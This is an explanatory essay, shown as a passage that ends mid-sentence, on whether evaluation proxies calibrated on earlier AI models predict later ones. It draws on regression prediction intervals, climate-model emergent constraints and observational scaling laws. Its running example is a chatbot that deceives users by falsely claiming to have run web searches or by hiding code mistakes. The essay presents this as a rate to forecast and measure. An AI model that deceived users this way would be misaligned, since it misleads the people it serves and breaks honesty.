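# Do evaluation proxies calibrated on earlier AI models predict the behaviour of later ones?

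## What it means for a proxy to predict a later model

An evaluation proxy is a cheap measurement used in place of one that would be slow, expensive or impossible to make in time. For example, a developer a few weeks from releasing a chatbot may want to know how often it will deceive users, such as by claiming to have run a web search that it never ran. Nobody can observe that rate before the public starts using the model. But the developer has a test of a few hundred awkward prompts, which takes an afternoon to run, and a record of earlier chatbots' scores on the test and their known rates of deception in real use. If those scores and rates rose and fell together, the new model's score should give some idea of its future rate.

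Here the target is the rate in real use, the proxy is the test score, and the calibration set is the earlier chatbots, on which the developer has measured both. The proxy can predict the behaviour of a later model generation only if the relation fitted on the calibration set still holds for that generation. A generation is a group of models from the same period or series, built with broadly the same methods. A new generation may bring new training methods and new ways of misbehaving, so the relation may not hold.

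Safety testing already relies on proxies to predict how models will behave. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual routine for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that estimate its ability to do so, and take some action, such as withholding release, if the model can do the tasks. This routine rests on the assumptions that the proxy tasks are valid and that forecasts about future models are accurate, and they argue that developers should state and defend these assumptions openly.

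### From a test score to a forecast

In its simplest form the forecast is ordinary linear regression.

1. Measure the proxy x and the target y on each of the n models in the calibration set.
2. Fit the line y = a + bx, choosing a and b so that the squared misses add up to as little as possible. Where rates span several orders of magnitude, take logarithms of both quantities first.
3. Measure the proxy on the new model. Call the result x₀.
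4. Read off the forecast ŷ₀ = a + bx₀ and put a prediction interval around it.
5. After release, measure the target and compare.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared several methods, including fitting such a line on logarithmic scales to earlier GPT-5 models.

The prediction interval is the range in which one new model's target should fall with a stated probability if the old relation still holds. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a course text on simple linear regression, gives the formula, which in the notation above is:

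ŷ₀ ± t · √( s² · [ 1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ] )

Here x̄ is the average proxy score in the calibration set, and s² is the mean squared error, the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − 2. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, t is close to 2 when there are many models and rises steeply as the number of models becomes small.

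Inside the square brackets, the 1 stands for the scatter of individual models around the line, the 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope affects predictions more the further they are from the middle of the old scores, so the interval widens with that distance. More data shrinks the height and slope terms but not the scatter. With a large sample, as the lecture notes *Prediction Intervals* point out, all the uncertainty comes from the deviation of the single new case. Penn State's example uses skin cancer mortality in 49 American states. At 40 degrees north, the 95% interval for the average death rate runs from about 145 to 156 per 10 million people, while the interval for one place at that latitude runs from 111 to 189. A developer about to release one model needs the second kind of interval, because it is predicting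 a single case.

Forty-nine is also a luxury. An invented case shows what happens with the numbers that AI developers have. Let the old models sit at even steps along the proxy, let the new model lie one step beyond the last of them, and let the typical miss be 0.15 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 40%. The formula then gives these 95% intervals:

| Models in the calibration set | Multiplier t | Half-width of the interval, in units of s | Factor either way |
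|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 23.2 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | about 10 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | about 2.6 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 2.2 | about 2.1 |

A prediction interval calculated from three models is too wide to be useful, even if the points lie close to a line. With four models, it is still very wide. Increasing the number of models from ten to thirty narrows it only a little, because by then most of the width comes from the scatter of the points around the line.

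A careful evaluator should treat even these figures as a minimum estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. Penn State says the formula requires the new x to lie within the range of the old ones, the relation to be linear, and the errors to be independent, equally spread and normal. The prediction interval depends strongly on normality. New AI models often break the range condition, since they tend to score beyond anything in the calibration set. They probably break independence too, because models from one developer share data and training recipes and so tend to miss the line in the same direction. The calibration set therefore contains less information than its size suggests. Most important, the formula does not account for a change in a or b themselves, which statisticians call a structural break and test for separately.

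### Level, rank and direction

People who say that a proxy "predicts" a target may mean different things. The strongest claim is that it predicts the level of a behaviour, for example that the new model will deceive users in about 15 of every 100,000 conversations. A weaker claim is that it predicts only rank, such as whether model A will deceive users more often than model B. It may also predict only direction, meaning whether the new model will be better or worse than the one it replaces.

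A proxy can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Suppose the previous chatbot's rate was 20 per 100,000. A forecast of 5 followed by an outcome of 15 gets the direction right but the level wrong by a factor of three. A forecast of 21 followed by an outcome of 19 is within about 10% of the level but gets the direction wrong. A test that always yields ten times the true rate ranks every model correctly but gets every level wrong. Regression would correct that bias, but only while the factor stays at ten. A high correlation between proxy and target, the figure evaluators most often quote, doesn't rule out such a bias either, because multiplying every forecast by ten leaves the correlation unchanged.

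Williams and colleagues score direction and level separately. They call accuracy about the level "the most ambitious measure of success", reasoning that a forecaster who gets the level right will also get the direction right. This is true when the change from one model to the next is larger than the forecast error. When the change is smaller, as with the 21 and the 19, even a very good forecast of the level predicts the direction little better than chance.

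The accuracy of predicted rankings also depends on the gaps between scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public results of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built BenchPress, which predicts missing scores from known ones. When they hid known scores and used BenchPress to predict them, the median error was 4.6 points. The completed table put two models in the right order on the same benchmark for 83.8% of all pairs that were not tied, 88.0% of pairs whose true scores were at least two points apart, and 92.1% of those at least five points apart. These figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing. But the method is weakest when scores are nearly equal, and the comparisons people care about most are often between rival new models with nearly equal scores.

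What a proxy needs to predict depends on the decision. A developer with a rule against releasing any model above a fixed rate of misbehaviour needs it to predict the level of misbehaviour. A developer choosing between two candidate versions needs only their rank. A developer who only wants a warning that misbehaviour is about to get worse needs the direction of the change, and perhaps its rough size.

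### Random tests and tests by date

The easy way to check a fitted relation is to set some models aside, fit on the rest and see how close the predictions come. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) does this in a typical way, splitting the models in each table of benchmark scores into ten groups and predicting each group from the other nine. This is the right test for filling gaps in an existing table, but it is much too lenient for forecasting later models.

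Testing a proxy on randomly held-out models can overstate how well it predicts later ones. A model picked at random from the middle of the table has weaker and stronger models on either side, so the fit only has to interpolate, whereas a model released next month may lie beyond all of them. A held-out model also often has a closely related model in the fit, with the same training data and perhaps a slightly different size, which makes it much easier to predict. The most serious problem is that a random split mixes generations. If the relation between proxy and target changed last year, models from before and after the change land on both sides of the split. The fitted line becomes a compromise between the old relation and the new, the errors look moderate, and the evaluator doesn't learn how well a line fitted only to the old models would have predicted the new ones.

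A split by date puts the evaluator in the position of someone predicting a later model. The evaluator fits the relation between proxy and behaviour only on models released before a chosen date, and tests it only on models released after. In the rolling version, the evaluator repeats this for each new release, adding the model to the calibration set after scoring the forecast for it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that "real deployment is stricter" than their random test, and they also ran a split by date. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, they fitted BenchPress on earlier releases alone, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. With five scores revealed, the median error was 4.83 points. This is close to the random test's 4.6 points, but it does not show that time makes no difference, because the two tests revealed different amounts about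 each model and the test by date counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. A little information from later models also leaked into the test by date, because the predictor's settings had been chosen on the full table. A strict split would choose those settings, as well as fit the predictor, using earlier models alone.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) studied methods that predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a small part of the questions. When the test models resembled the models used for fitting, the fitted methods beat a simple average score on a random sample of questions. When the methods were fitted on the weakest 50% or 70% of models and tested on the strongest 30%, nearly all of them did worse than that average. The simple average doesn't rely on patterns learned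 from weaker models, so it isn't affected when those patterns fail to hold for stronger ones. Strength is not the same as release date, but newer models are mostly stronger, so this test is close to the situation of a developer with a new flagship model.

An evaluation can also become less predictive as its test items age, even if the model stays the same. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) covers 12 datasets whose items carry dates and reports that the older an evaluation is, the worse it predicts a model's performance on newer items. A proxy that relies on a fixed set of old prompts is open to this error as well as the separate error from a change of model.

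Splitting by date leaves few models to test, because it tests predictions only for the later ones, whereas ten-fold cross-validation tests them for every model in the table. If the later models all come from one generation, they amount to a single test of whether the relation holds after a change of generation.

### The forecast that nothing will change

Suppose a proxy is calibrated on earlier models and predicts the rate of deception in later ones with an average error of 20%. Whether that error is good depends on how much the rate changes between releases. If it typically changes by 10% from one chatbot to the next, a developer would do better to skip the test and assume that the new model's rate will match the last one's.

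To be useful, a proxy has to beat the no-change baseline, which predicts that the next model will have the same figure as the last one. The skill score measures this as 1 − (average error of the proxy's forecasts ÷ average error of the no-change forecasts). At zero, the proxy's forecasts are no more accurate than the baseline's, and below zero they are less accurate. The baseline can be fairly accurate because new versions in a series are often modest revisions of the old ones. Williams and colleagues, who call it the previous-rate baseline, found it hard to beat overall.

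A no-change forecast fails when the target changes sharply from one model to the next, and those are the changes a safety team most needs to know about. This is a reason to also report how a proxy does on the targets that moved a lot. But nobody knows beforehand which targets those will be, and selecting them afterwards biases the comparison against the no-change forecast, because its error is by definition the size of the move. A proxy that beats the no-change forecast on large moves but loses to it everywhere else works as an alarm, and its evaluation should include its false alarms.

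The no-change baseline is too weak for some targets. Benchmark scores mostly rise with each release, so a forecast of no change is easy to beat, and continuing the recent trend is a fairer baseline. For predictions of whether a score will rise or fall, the baseline should be to always predict a rise, which would be right 90% of the time if nine in ten scores rose with each release.

In April 2024, Alan Chan proposed testing how well developers can predict their models' behaviour. He called these tests prediction evaluations in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. In his main example, a regulator takes the tests a developer has submitted and builds a wider set of the same kind. It describes the new tests to the developer, prevents the developer from running them, and asks for a yes or no on whether the model will succeed at each. Then someone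 runs the tests and marks the answers. A developer who does little better than 50% evidently does not understand how its results generalise, and the regulator might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block release. As a possible pass mark, Chan proposed beating a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

Chan wrote about predicting one model's results on new tests, whereas a calibration set is used to predict a new model's behaviour from old models, but the scoring problems are the same. Underestimating a dangerous capability may harm society more than overestimating it, so a regulator might punish underestimates more heavily. Developers would then learn to overestimate everything. Chan suggested grading the reasoning behind a forecast as well as the number, or looking for forecasters who consistently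 overestimate. He also raised an objection to his own scheme, that a developer who doubts its tests could run more of them and skip the predictions. This objection is strong for capabilities that a laboratory can test directly, but much weaker for a rate of misbehaviour in real use, because the developer has no further tests to run before release.

Such scoring needs a history of forecasts and outcomes. In November 2024 Barnett and Thiergart observed that no such track record existed for forecasts of AI capabilities, and that there might be too few model generations to build one. Under the regression formula, a developer who starts with no data needs three released models before a forecast can carry an interval, because a line through two points fits both exactly and leaves no errors from which to estimate the scatter. The fourth release is the first that can test that forecast and its interval.

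## Climate models: relations fitted on one generation and tested on the next

Climate scientists have several times fitted relations across one generation of computer models and checked them on a later one, which gives them a kind of track record that AI evaluators lack. By 2017 they had proposed at least 19 such relations for a single quantity, how much the Earth will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Most of the relations that researchers rechecked were weaker in newer models, though a few held up well.

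### How an emergent constraint works

A climate model calculates the movement of air, water and heat from physical equations. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically about four million, each far wider than most clouds. Modellers therefore have to represent clouds and other small processes with approximate formulas. As Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, the same process usually has several defensible formulas. Research centres choose different ones, so their models predict different future climates from the same rise in greenhouse gases.

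An ensemble is a group of models that run the same experiment. The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, in which research centres around the world run a common set of experiments. CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 are successive generations of these ensembles, and the studies below use at most a few dozen models from each.

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the rise in average surface temperature that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 2.1 to 4.7°C for CMIP5 models and 1.8 to 5.6°C for CMIP6 models. An emergent constraint is an attempt to narrow such a range using something scientists can observe now.

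The method uses the same regression as the chatbot forecast, with the Earth in place of the new chatbot. The proxy x is a feature of today's climate that researchers can calculate in every model and measure on the real Earth, and the target y is climate sensitivity. The only addition is the error in measuring the Earth, which adds roughly b²σₓ² to the variance of the estimate, where b is the slope of the line and σₓ is the standard deviation of that error. Scientists call the relation "emergent" because it appears only when many models are compared.

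The method assumes that the Earth lies on the same line as the models, apart from ordinary scatter. Nobody can check this directly, because the warming in question is far in the future. Researchers can instead test whether the line still holds for models that were not used to fit it.

### Temperature variability as a proxy

In 2018 Peter Cox and colleagues proposed estimating climate sensitivity from how much the Earth's temperature varies from year to year. They reasoned that a climate that returns slowly to normal after a small random disturbance will also warm a lot under a lasting one.

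Williamson and colleagues, who include Cox, give the theory. Let T be the departure of global temperature from normal, F the disturbance to the planet's energy balance, and τ the time in years that a departure takes to fade. The simplest possible climate obeys

dT/dt + T/τ = μF

where μ is the rate of warming per unit of disturbance. If F stays constant, T eventually settles at τμF, so the sensitivity per unit of disturbance is ξ = τμ. If F instead varies at random from year to year, the same equation gives two results:

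σ_T = ξ · σ_F / √(2τ)

α = e^(−1/τ)

Here σ_T and σ_F are the standard deviations of temperature and disturbance, and α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next year's. The second result gives τ = −1/ln α. Substituting this into the first gives

ξ = √2 · (σ_T / σ_F) / √(−ln α)

If the random disturbances and the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide are each about the same size in every model, climate sensitivity is proportional to Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α), which anyone can calculate from a temperature record. For example, if two models' temperatures vary by the same amount (σ_T) but their year-to-year correlations (α) are 0.5 and 0.7, the second should have a sensitivity about 40% higher.

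Cox and colleagues calculated Ψ for a set of CMIP5 models and fitted a line relating it to climate sensitivity. They then calculated the Earth's Ψ from the historical temperature record and used the line to estimate a sensitivity of 2.8°C, with a 66% chance that the true figure lies between 2.2 and 3.4°C. That range is less than half as wide as the 1.5 to 4.5°C previously given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

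Critics replied that the result depended on which models the team had included, the length of the record, and how the team had separated random variation from the warming trend. Another group showed that the straight-line relation between Ψ and sensitivity no longer holds when the simple climate model includes a deep ocean. Still, Cox and colleagues had derived their proxy from a physical argument, which most proposers of emergent constraints had not done.

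### Chance correlations

Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, examined 19 proposed constraints, including Cox's. Their main worry was that some of the correlations were flukes. A climate model produces a huge number of outputs, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find one that correlates with sensitivity by chance. If n independent candidates have no real connection to sensitivity, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five candidates and 64% for twenty. This can happen without anyone intending it, because scientists publish the strong correlations they find and not the failures.

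Small ensembles make the problem worse. Williamson and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary climate models that produce only random numbers. With 100 outputs per model, there are 4,950 pairs of outputs to correlate, so about 250 should pass a 5% test by chance. The correlation required to pass is 0.36 in an ensemble of 30 models but 0.88 in an ensemble of five, so the chance correlations in the smaller ensemble would look very convincing on a graph.

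One could in principle correct for the number of attempts, but nobody knows how many a whole field has made. Caldwell and colleagues therefore put little weight on formal significance and tested whether each constraint had a sound physical explanation. They looked for a mechanism clear enough to test, a correlation that came mainly from the process and region named in that mechanism, and a correlation that persisted when the set of models changed.

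To find where a correlation came from, they split each model's sensitivity into contributions from separate feedbacks. A feedback is an effect of warming that strengthens or weakens the warming, such as melting snow that exposes darker ground. If Tⱼ is the contribution of feedback j, then the correlation of a proxy X with climate sensitivity (ECS) is a weighted sum:

corr(X, ECS) = Σⱼ [σ(Tⱼ) / σ(ECS)] · corr(X, Tⱼ)

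A proxy that supposedly works through low clouds should get most of its correlation from the cloud term. As a rule of thumb, they wanted the largest term to be at least twice the size of any other, unless there was a good physical reason for a mixture.

They judged only four of the 19 constraints credible, all involving low clouds over tropical and subtropical oceans. Six were not credible, three were ambiguous, and six had no explanation clear enough to test. One of the proxies judged not credible was the size of the seasonal temperature cycle, whose correlation with sensitivity was +0.4 in the original CMIP1 models, −0.36 in CMIP3 and +0.35 in CMIP5. Two others were found by searching a humidity map for the places where humidity correlated best with sensitivity in CMIP3. In CMIP5 the correlation at those places was very weak, as one would expect if the search had picked up noise. A fourth,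 a measure of small-scale mixing in the lower atmosphere, was meant to work through low clouds but got most of its CMIP5 correlation from other feedbacks. Cox's constraint was ambiguous because its theory is not tied to a particular feedback, so the method could not test it.

Five of the 19 constraints were proposed before CMIP5, so they could be tested on models their proposers had never seen. Four failed, and the one that passed was proposed by Evgeny Volodin in 2008, based on the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes. Caldwell and colleagues had called the reasoning behind it dubious, so a relation can still last without an accepted mechanism.

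### From CMIP5 to CMIP6

Schlund and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale when CMIP6 arrived. They took 11 constraints that other researchers had published before CMIP6 data existed and fitted each one separately to the CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. The table shows how much of the variation in sensitivity between models each proxy explained (R²), the best estimate of the Earth's sensitivity from each fit, and Caldwell and colleagues' earlier verdict.

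| Observable feature of today's climate | Earlier verdict | R², CMIP5 | R², CMIP6 | Estimate, CMIP5 (°C) | Estimate, CMIP6 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of tropical low clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | Credible | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.72 | 4.32 |
| Large-scale mixing in the lower tropical atmosphere | Credible | 0.28 | 0.03 | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Seasonal response of low cloud cover to sea temperature | Credible | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3.35 | 3.79 |
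| Small-scale mixing in the lower tropical atmosphere | Not credible | 0.13 | 0.12 | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Sum of large- and small-scale mixing | Not credible | 0.41 | 0.16 | 3.42 | 3.67 |
| Temperature variability (Cox) | Ambiguous | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3.03 | 3.71 |
| Southern edge of the tropical air circulation | Ambiguous | 0.18 | below 0.01 | 2.97 | 3.75 |
| Error in the vertical profile of humidity | Untestable | 0.08 | 0.05 | 3.30 | 3.77 |
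| Rainfall error over the south-eastern tropical Pacific | Untestable | 0.33 | below 0.01 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Cloud cover, tropics against southern mid-latitudes (Volodin) | Untestable | 0.38 | 0.18 | 3.74 | 4.21 |
| Humidity difference between north and south tropical Pacific | Not examined | 0.24 | 0.06 | 3.88 | 4.15 |

Ten of the 11 proxies explained less variance in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. Across those ten, the average R² fell from 0.27 to about 0.07. Eight proxies passed a 5% significance test in CMIP5, but only three of them passed again in CMIP6. The slope for the humidity profile changed sign. Two proxies that had failed in CMIP5 passed in CMIP6, bringing the total to five of 11, still far more than would be expected by chance. So there was some real signal in the set, but much less than the original papers had suggested.

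The fitted lines also moved, and the best estimates of sensitivity rose by 12% on average, because CMIP6 models tend to have higher sensitivities than CMIP5 models with the same proxy values. For a CMIP6 model whose Ψ matched the Earth's, the CMIP5 line would have predicted a sensitivity of 3.0°C, but the typical value for such a model was 3.7°C. Most of the new estimates still fell within the old 66% ranges, so those ranges partly allowed for the shift. But when Schlund and colleagues refitted the relations to CMIP6, the ranges widened by 51% on average.

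Only one proxy improved from CMIP5 to CMIP6, and its results show how unreliable small samples can be. Chengxing Zhai and colleagues had proposed this proxy, the seasonal response of low cloud, using a particular set of models. On the CMIP5 models in that set, excluding one with no public data, its R² is 0.38. R² fell to 0.05 when Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models, then rose to 0.62 in CMIP6. Anyone who had seen only the full CMIP5 results would have rejected the proxy that worked best in CMIP6.

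Caldwell and colleagues judged the constraints before the CMIP6 results came in, so we can use the table as a small test of whether a known mechanism helped. Two of the three constraints in the table that they had judged credible were significant in CMIP6, compared with three of the seven they had judged less favourably. The difference is in the expected direction, but ten cases provide almost no evidence, and large-scale mixing lost nearly all its predictive value despite a credible mechanism.

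Schlund and colleagues think the main cause was a change in how models represent clouds. In CMIP5, most of the variation in sensitivity came from low clouds over tropical oceans, so a proxy for those clouds also worked fairly well for total sensitivity. In CMIP6, many modellers changed their treatment of clouds that contain both ice and liquid water, and clouds over the Southern Ocean became another important source of variation. A proxy might still have tracked tropical clouds accurately, but those clouds now explained less of the variation in total sensitivity. The researchers accept that some of the original correlations may have been due to chance, and they cannot distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

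The cloud explanation may also account for the failure of Cox's constraint. The constraint uses temperature variability, which should reflect all feedbacks together, but Caldwell and colleagues had found that its correlation with sensitivity in CMIP5 came mostly through clouds.

### When all the models leave out the same thing

A relation can hold across every available model and still be wrong about the Earth. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, show how this happens with two toy climates. In the simpler one, the ocean is a single layer that warms and cools as a whole:

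C · dT/dt = F − λT

C is the heat capacity, and λ sets how strongly the planet sheds heat as it warms. The other climate adds a deep ocean that slowly absorbs heat from the layer above. The researchers made 50 versions of each climate by varying the constants. They then raised the heating from carbon dioxide steadily for 140 years and held it constant for another 140.

In the single-layer versions, warming by year 70 predicts warming at year 280 very well. In the versions with a deep ocean, it still predicts warming at year 140 but is much worse for year 280. The deep ocean keeps warming long after carbon dioxide has stopped rising, and the first 70 years give little indication of how much of that warming is still to come. A metric like Cox's Ψ also predicts warming at year 280 well in the single-layer versions, but it does even worse than early warming in the deep-ocean versions, where it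 has little or no correlation with warming at year 280.

A scientist who had only the single-layer models would see a strong correlation with a sensible physical explanation, and would make a precise but wrong prediction for a planet with a deep ocean. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that a very strong relation can be a warning sign, because relations are easiest to find when the models are built in similar ways. They suspect that a published constraint on how much carbon tropical land will lose as it warms arises from this kind of similarity. Many CMIP5 models calculate the release of carbon from soil with similar simple formulas, which reproduce the observed amounts of soil carbon poorly.

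The usual defence is to require a physical mechanism. Williamson and colleagues, writing before Sanderson's paper appeared, argue that researchers should start from a simplified theory whose assumptions others can test independently, and only then look for the predicted relation in the ensemble. This protects well against flukes, because fixing the theory in advance leaves researchers much less room to search for correlations.

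A mechanism is weaker protection against an omission that all the models share. The single-layer climate has a sound mechanism, and any test within that set of models would confirm it. Caldwell and colleagues' decomposition likewise shows which process drives a correlation in the models but cannot reveal a process that all of them lack. A mechanism protects against omissions only if someone also tests it against evidence from outside the ensemble, such as measurements of how much heat the real deep ocean absorbs.

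Sanderson and colleagues apply this reasoning to the constraints based on atmospheric mixing, which they consider among the more convincing. They ask whether mixing dominated the variation in CMIP5 because it is the largest uncertainty, or because modellers had not yet explored alternatives to their other formulas. The new cloud schemes in CMIP6 suggest that this lack of exploration was at least part of the reason.

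### Relations that lasted

The constraint with the best record concerns snow. As the climate warms, bright snow gives way to darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. Climate models differ almost threefold in the strength of this feedback. In 2006 Alex Hall and Xin Qu proposed estimating it from the same process in spring, when snow retreats across the Northern Hemisphere and satellites can measure the effect. Williamson and colleagues report a strong linear relation between the springtime and long-term feedbacks in three generations of models, CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6.

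Their theory helps to explain why. When the disturbance is a regular cycle such as the seasons, the long-term sensitivity is

ξ = (a_T / a_F) · √(1 + ω²τ²)

where a_T and a_F are the sizes of the swings in the response and in the disturbance, and ω is 2π per year for a seasonal cycle. If something responds within about two weeks, the square root is 1.03, so the seasonal response is almost equal to the long-term one. If the response takes five years, the factor is about 31, and the seasonal swing is of little use unless one also knows the response time accurately. Snow cover responds quickly, so the proxy and the target are nearly the same thing.

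Although the snow relation is reliable, it predicts only one feedback. That feedback matters a good deal for warming over northern land but accounts for only a small part of the differences in global sensitivity. Schlund and colleagues recommend likewise treating the cloud constraints as estimates of particular cloud processes. Caldwell and colleagues agree that relations for single feedbacks are easier to explain, but point out that they have limited practical value if the feedback has little effect on total warming.

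Another way to keep proxy and target close is to predict future warming from past warming. Femke Nijsse and colleagues did this in 2020 for the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after growing by 1% a year for 70 years. Their proxy was the warming between 1975 and 2013, when the cooling effect of air pollution was roughly constant and greenhouse gases caused most of the change. Sanderson and colleagues report that the correlation was strong in CMIP6 and was evidence against models with a transient response of 2.3°C or more. This kind of relation does not depend much on which feedbacks cause the warming, as long as the same ones keep operating.

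Even so, the evidence across generations is mixed. The relation was weaker and noisier in CMIP5, and a similar study by Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues found a weaker correlation after combining the two generations. Schlund and colleagues describe Tokarska's results for the two generations as similar, while Sanderson and colleagues advise caution until someone explains the differences. Recent warming also predicts equilibrium sensitivity poorly, for the same reason as in the toy climate with a deep ocean.

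The choice of period matters as well. Climate modellers have already used the whole historical temperature record to decide which models are fit to release, so it is not a better proxy than four decades of it, despite being longer. Models with quite different sensitivities reproduce the long record about equally well, because a strong response to carbon dioxide in one model is offset by strong cooling from pollution. Once developers have adjusted their models to match a measurement, that measurement is much less useful for distinguishing between them.

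### The comparison with AI

AI researchers do not appear to have used emergent constraints by name, so the following analogy has no literature of its own. A developer's earlier chatbots correspond to the ensemble of climate models, and its new chatbot corresponds to the Earth. The chatbots' test scores correspond to the observable feature of the climate, and their rates of deception in real use correspond to climate sensitivity.

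AI has the advantage that a developer can compare its forecast with the outcome within weeks of release, whereas climate scientists will not know for a very long time whether 2.8°C was right. A new chatbot also resembles its predecessors more than the Earth resembles a climate model, because the same people built it with many of the same methods. The move from CMIP5 to CMIP6, in which most relations weakened, is therefore a closer parallel than the step from climate models to the Earth.

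AI developers have fewer models to calibrate on than climate scientists do. Suppose a developer has five earlier models and 100 test scores for each, and looks for the test that best tracks deception in real use. Even if none of the tests is related to deception, about five of them should show a correlation stronger than 0.88 in either direction. The developer would do better to choose the test in advance, for a reason that it can check separately. For example, if chatbots falsely claim to have run web searches because their training rewarded confident answers, then a test that recreates that situation has a known mechanism linking it to real use. The developer could check that mechanism by changing the reward and seeing whether the false claims become rarer both in the test and in real use.

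Such a test might still predict false claims about searches quite well. But if a new training method led the next chatbot to deceive users in another way, such as by hiding mistakes in code, the test would miss the increase in total deception, much as the proxies for tropical clouds missed the changes over the Southern Ocean.

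## General capability scores as predictors of what later models can do

Evaluators have far more models to calibrate on if they pool those from every developer instead of using a single developer's releases. Hundreds of language models are public, and researchers have already run many of them on the same standard tests. A capability score summarises a model's results on such tests in one or a few numbers, which can serve as a proxy for performance on harder and more expensive tasks. Capability scores have predicted the performance of stronger models from that of weaker ones quite well, and also the performance of models released a few months later. Forecasts made nearly a year ahead were less accurate, and one of the benchmarks they covered turned out to be faulty.

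### From a table of benchmarks to a capability score

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses results from about 100 public models. The core set is 77 base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as chatbots. They come from 21 families of related models of different sizes, and have between 70 million and 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers tabulated their scores on eight benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual understanding. They call the method "observational" because it uses existing models, whereas ordinary scaling laws require training a series of models of increasing size.

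The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Strong models tend to do well on every benchmark, so the columns contain much of the same information. Principal component analysis takes advantage of this overlap. It subtracts each column's average, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component, or PC-1. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and the third is found the same way.

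PC-1 explained nearly 80% of the variance in the table, and the first three components together explained about 97%. PC-1 is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second component gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third to programming.

A single scale from weak to strong accounts for 80% of the differences between the models partly because the models vary so much. The smallest score at chance on several benchmarks, and the largest do well on nearly all. Rival flagship models are all near the top of that scale, so the other components probably matter more for telling them apart. Some benchmark scores also don't rise with general capability, so a general capability score would be a poor guide to the behaviours they measure. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, the smallest Pythia model scored 0.48 and the largest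 0.33.

To get from capability to a target, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the three components and y is its success rate on the target task, then apart from a small adjustment for guessing

y = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ stays near 0 for weak models, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 1, so the predicted success rate stays between 0 and 1. The equation is equivalent to ln[y/(1 − y)] = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α. This is the same linear relation as in the chatbot example, but with three proxies instead of one and the logarithm of the odds of success as the target.

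Pooling the model families assumes that two models with the same capability scores will do equally well on the target, whoever built them. Developers may still differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of computing power.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve on 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, and used it to predict the performance of 30 models trained with more. They calculated the principal components from the weaker models alone, so data from the stronger ones did not influence how the proxy was constructed.

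Some of the target tasks, such as unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and subtracting three-digit numbers, had a reputation for being unpredictable. Earlier researchers had labelled them "emergent" because small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. With dozens of models plotted instead of about five, the sudden jumps became steep but smooth curves. Results from models that were barely better than chance were often enough to forecast where scores would start to rise sharply, and the errors were much smaller than when training compute was the proxy.

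The predictions were weaker where the benchmarks did not cover the skill. On a task of transcribing speech sounds into phonetic symbols, the curve matched the general shape but missed the actual trend. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their eight benchmarks measured anything close to this skill. On Persian questions, the confidence intervals could be wide because so few of the weaker models had scored above chance.

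The choice of calibration models also made a large difference. Twelve of the 47 models, selected to minimise the expected prediction error, gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole set, while 16 chosen at random did much worse. The selected models covered a wide range of capabilities, which fits the regression formula, where a wider spread of proxy scores makes the slope more certain.

The most striking result concerns agents, which are models that act over many steps, for example by issuing commands to a computer. Ruan and colleagues took chat models' overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top tenth of models on each. That meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The curve predicted all three held-out results accurately from simple benchmarks, although the best model in the fit scored more than ten points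 lower. The fitted relation for AgentBench, with y as the score and every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1, was approximately

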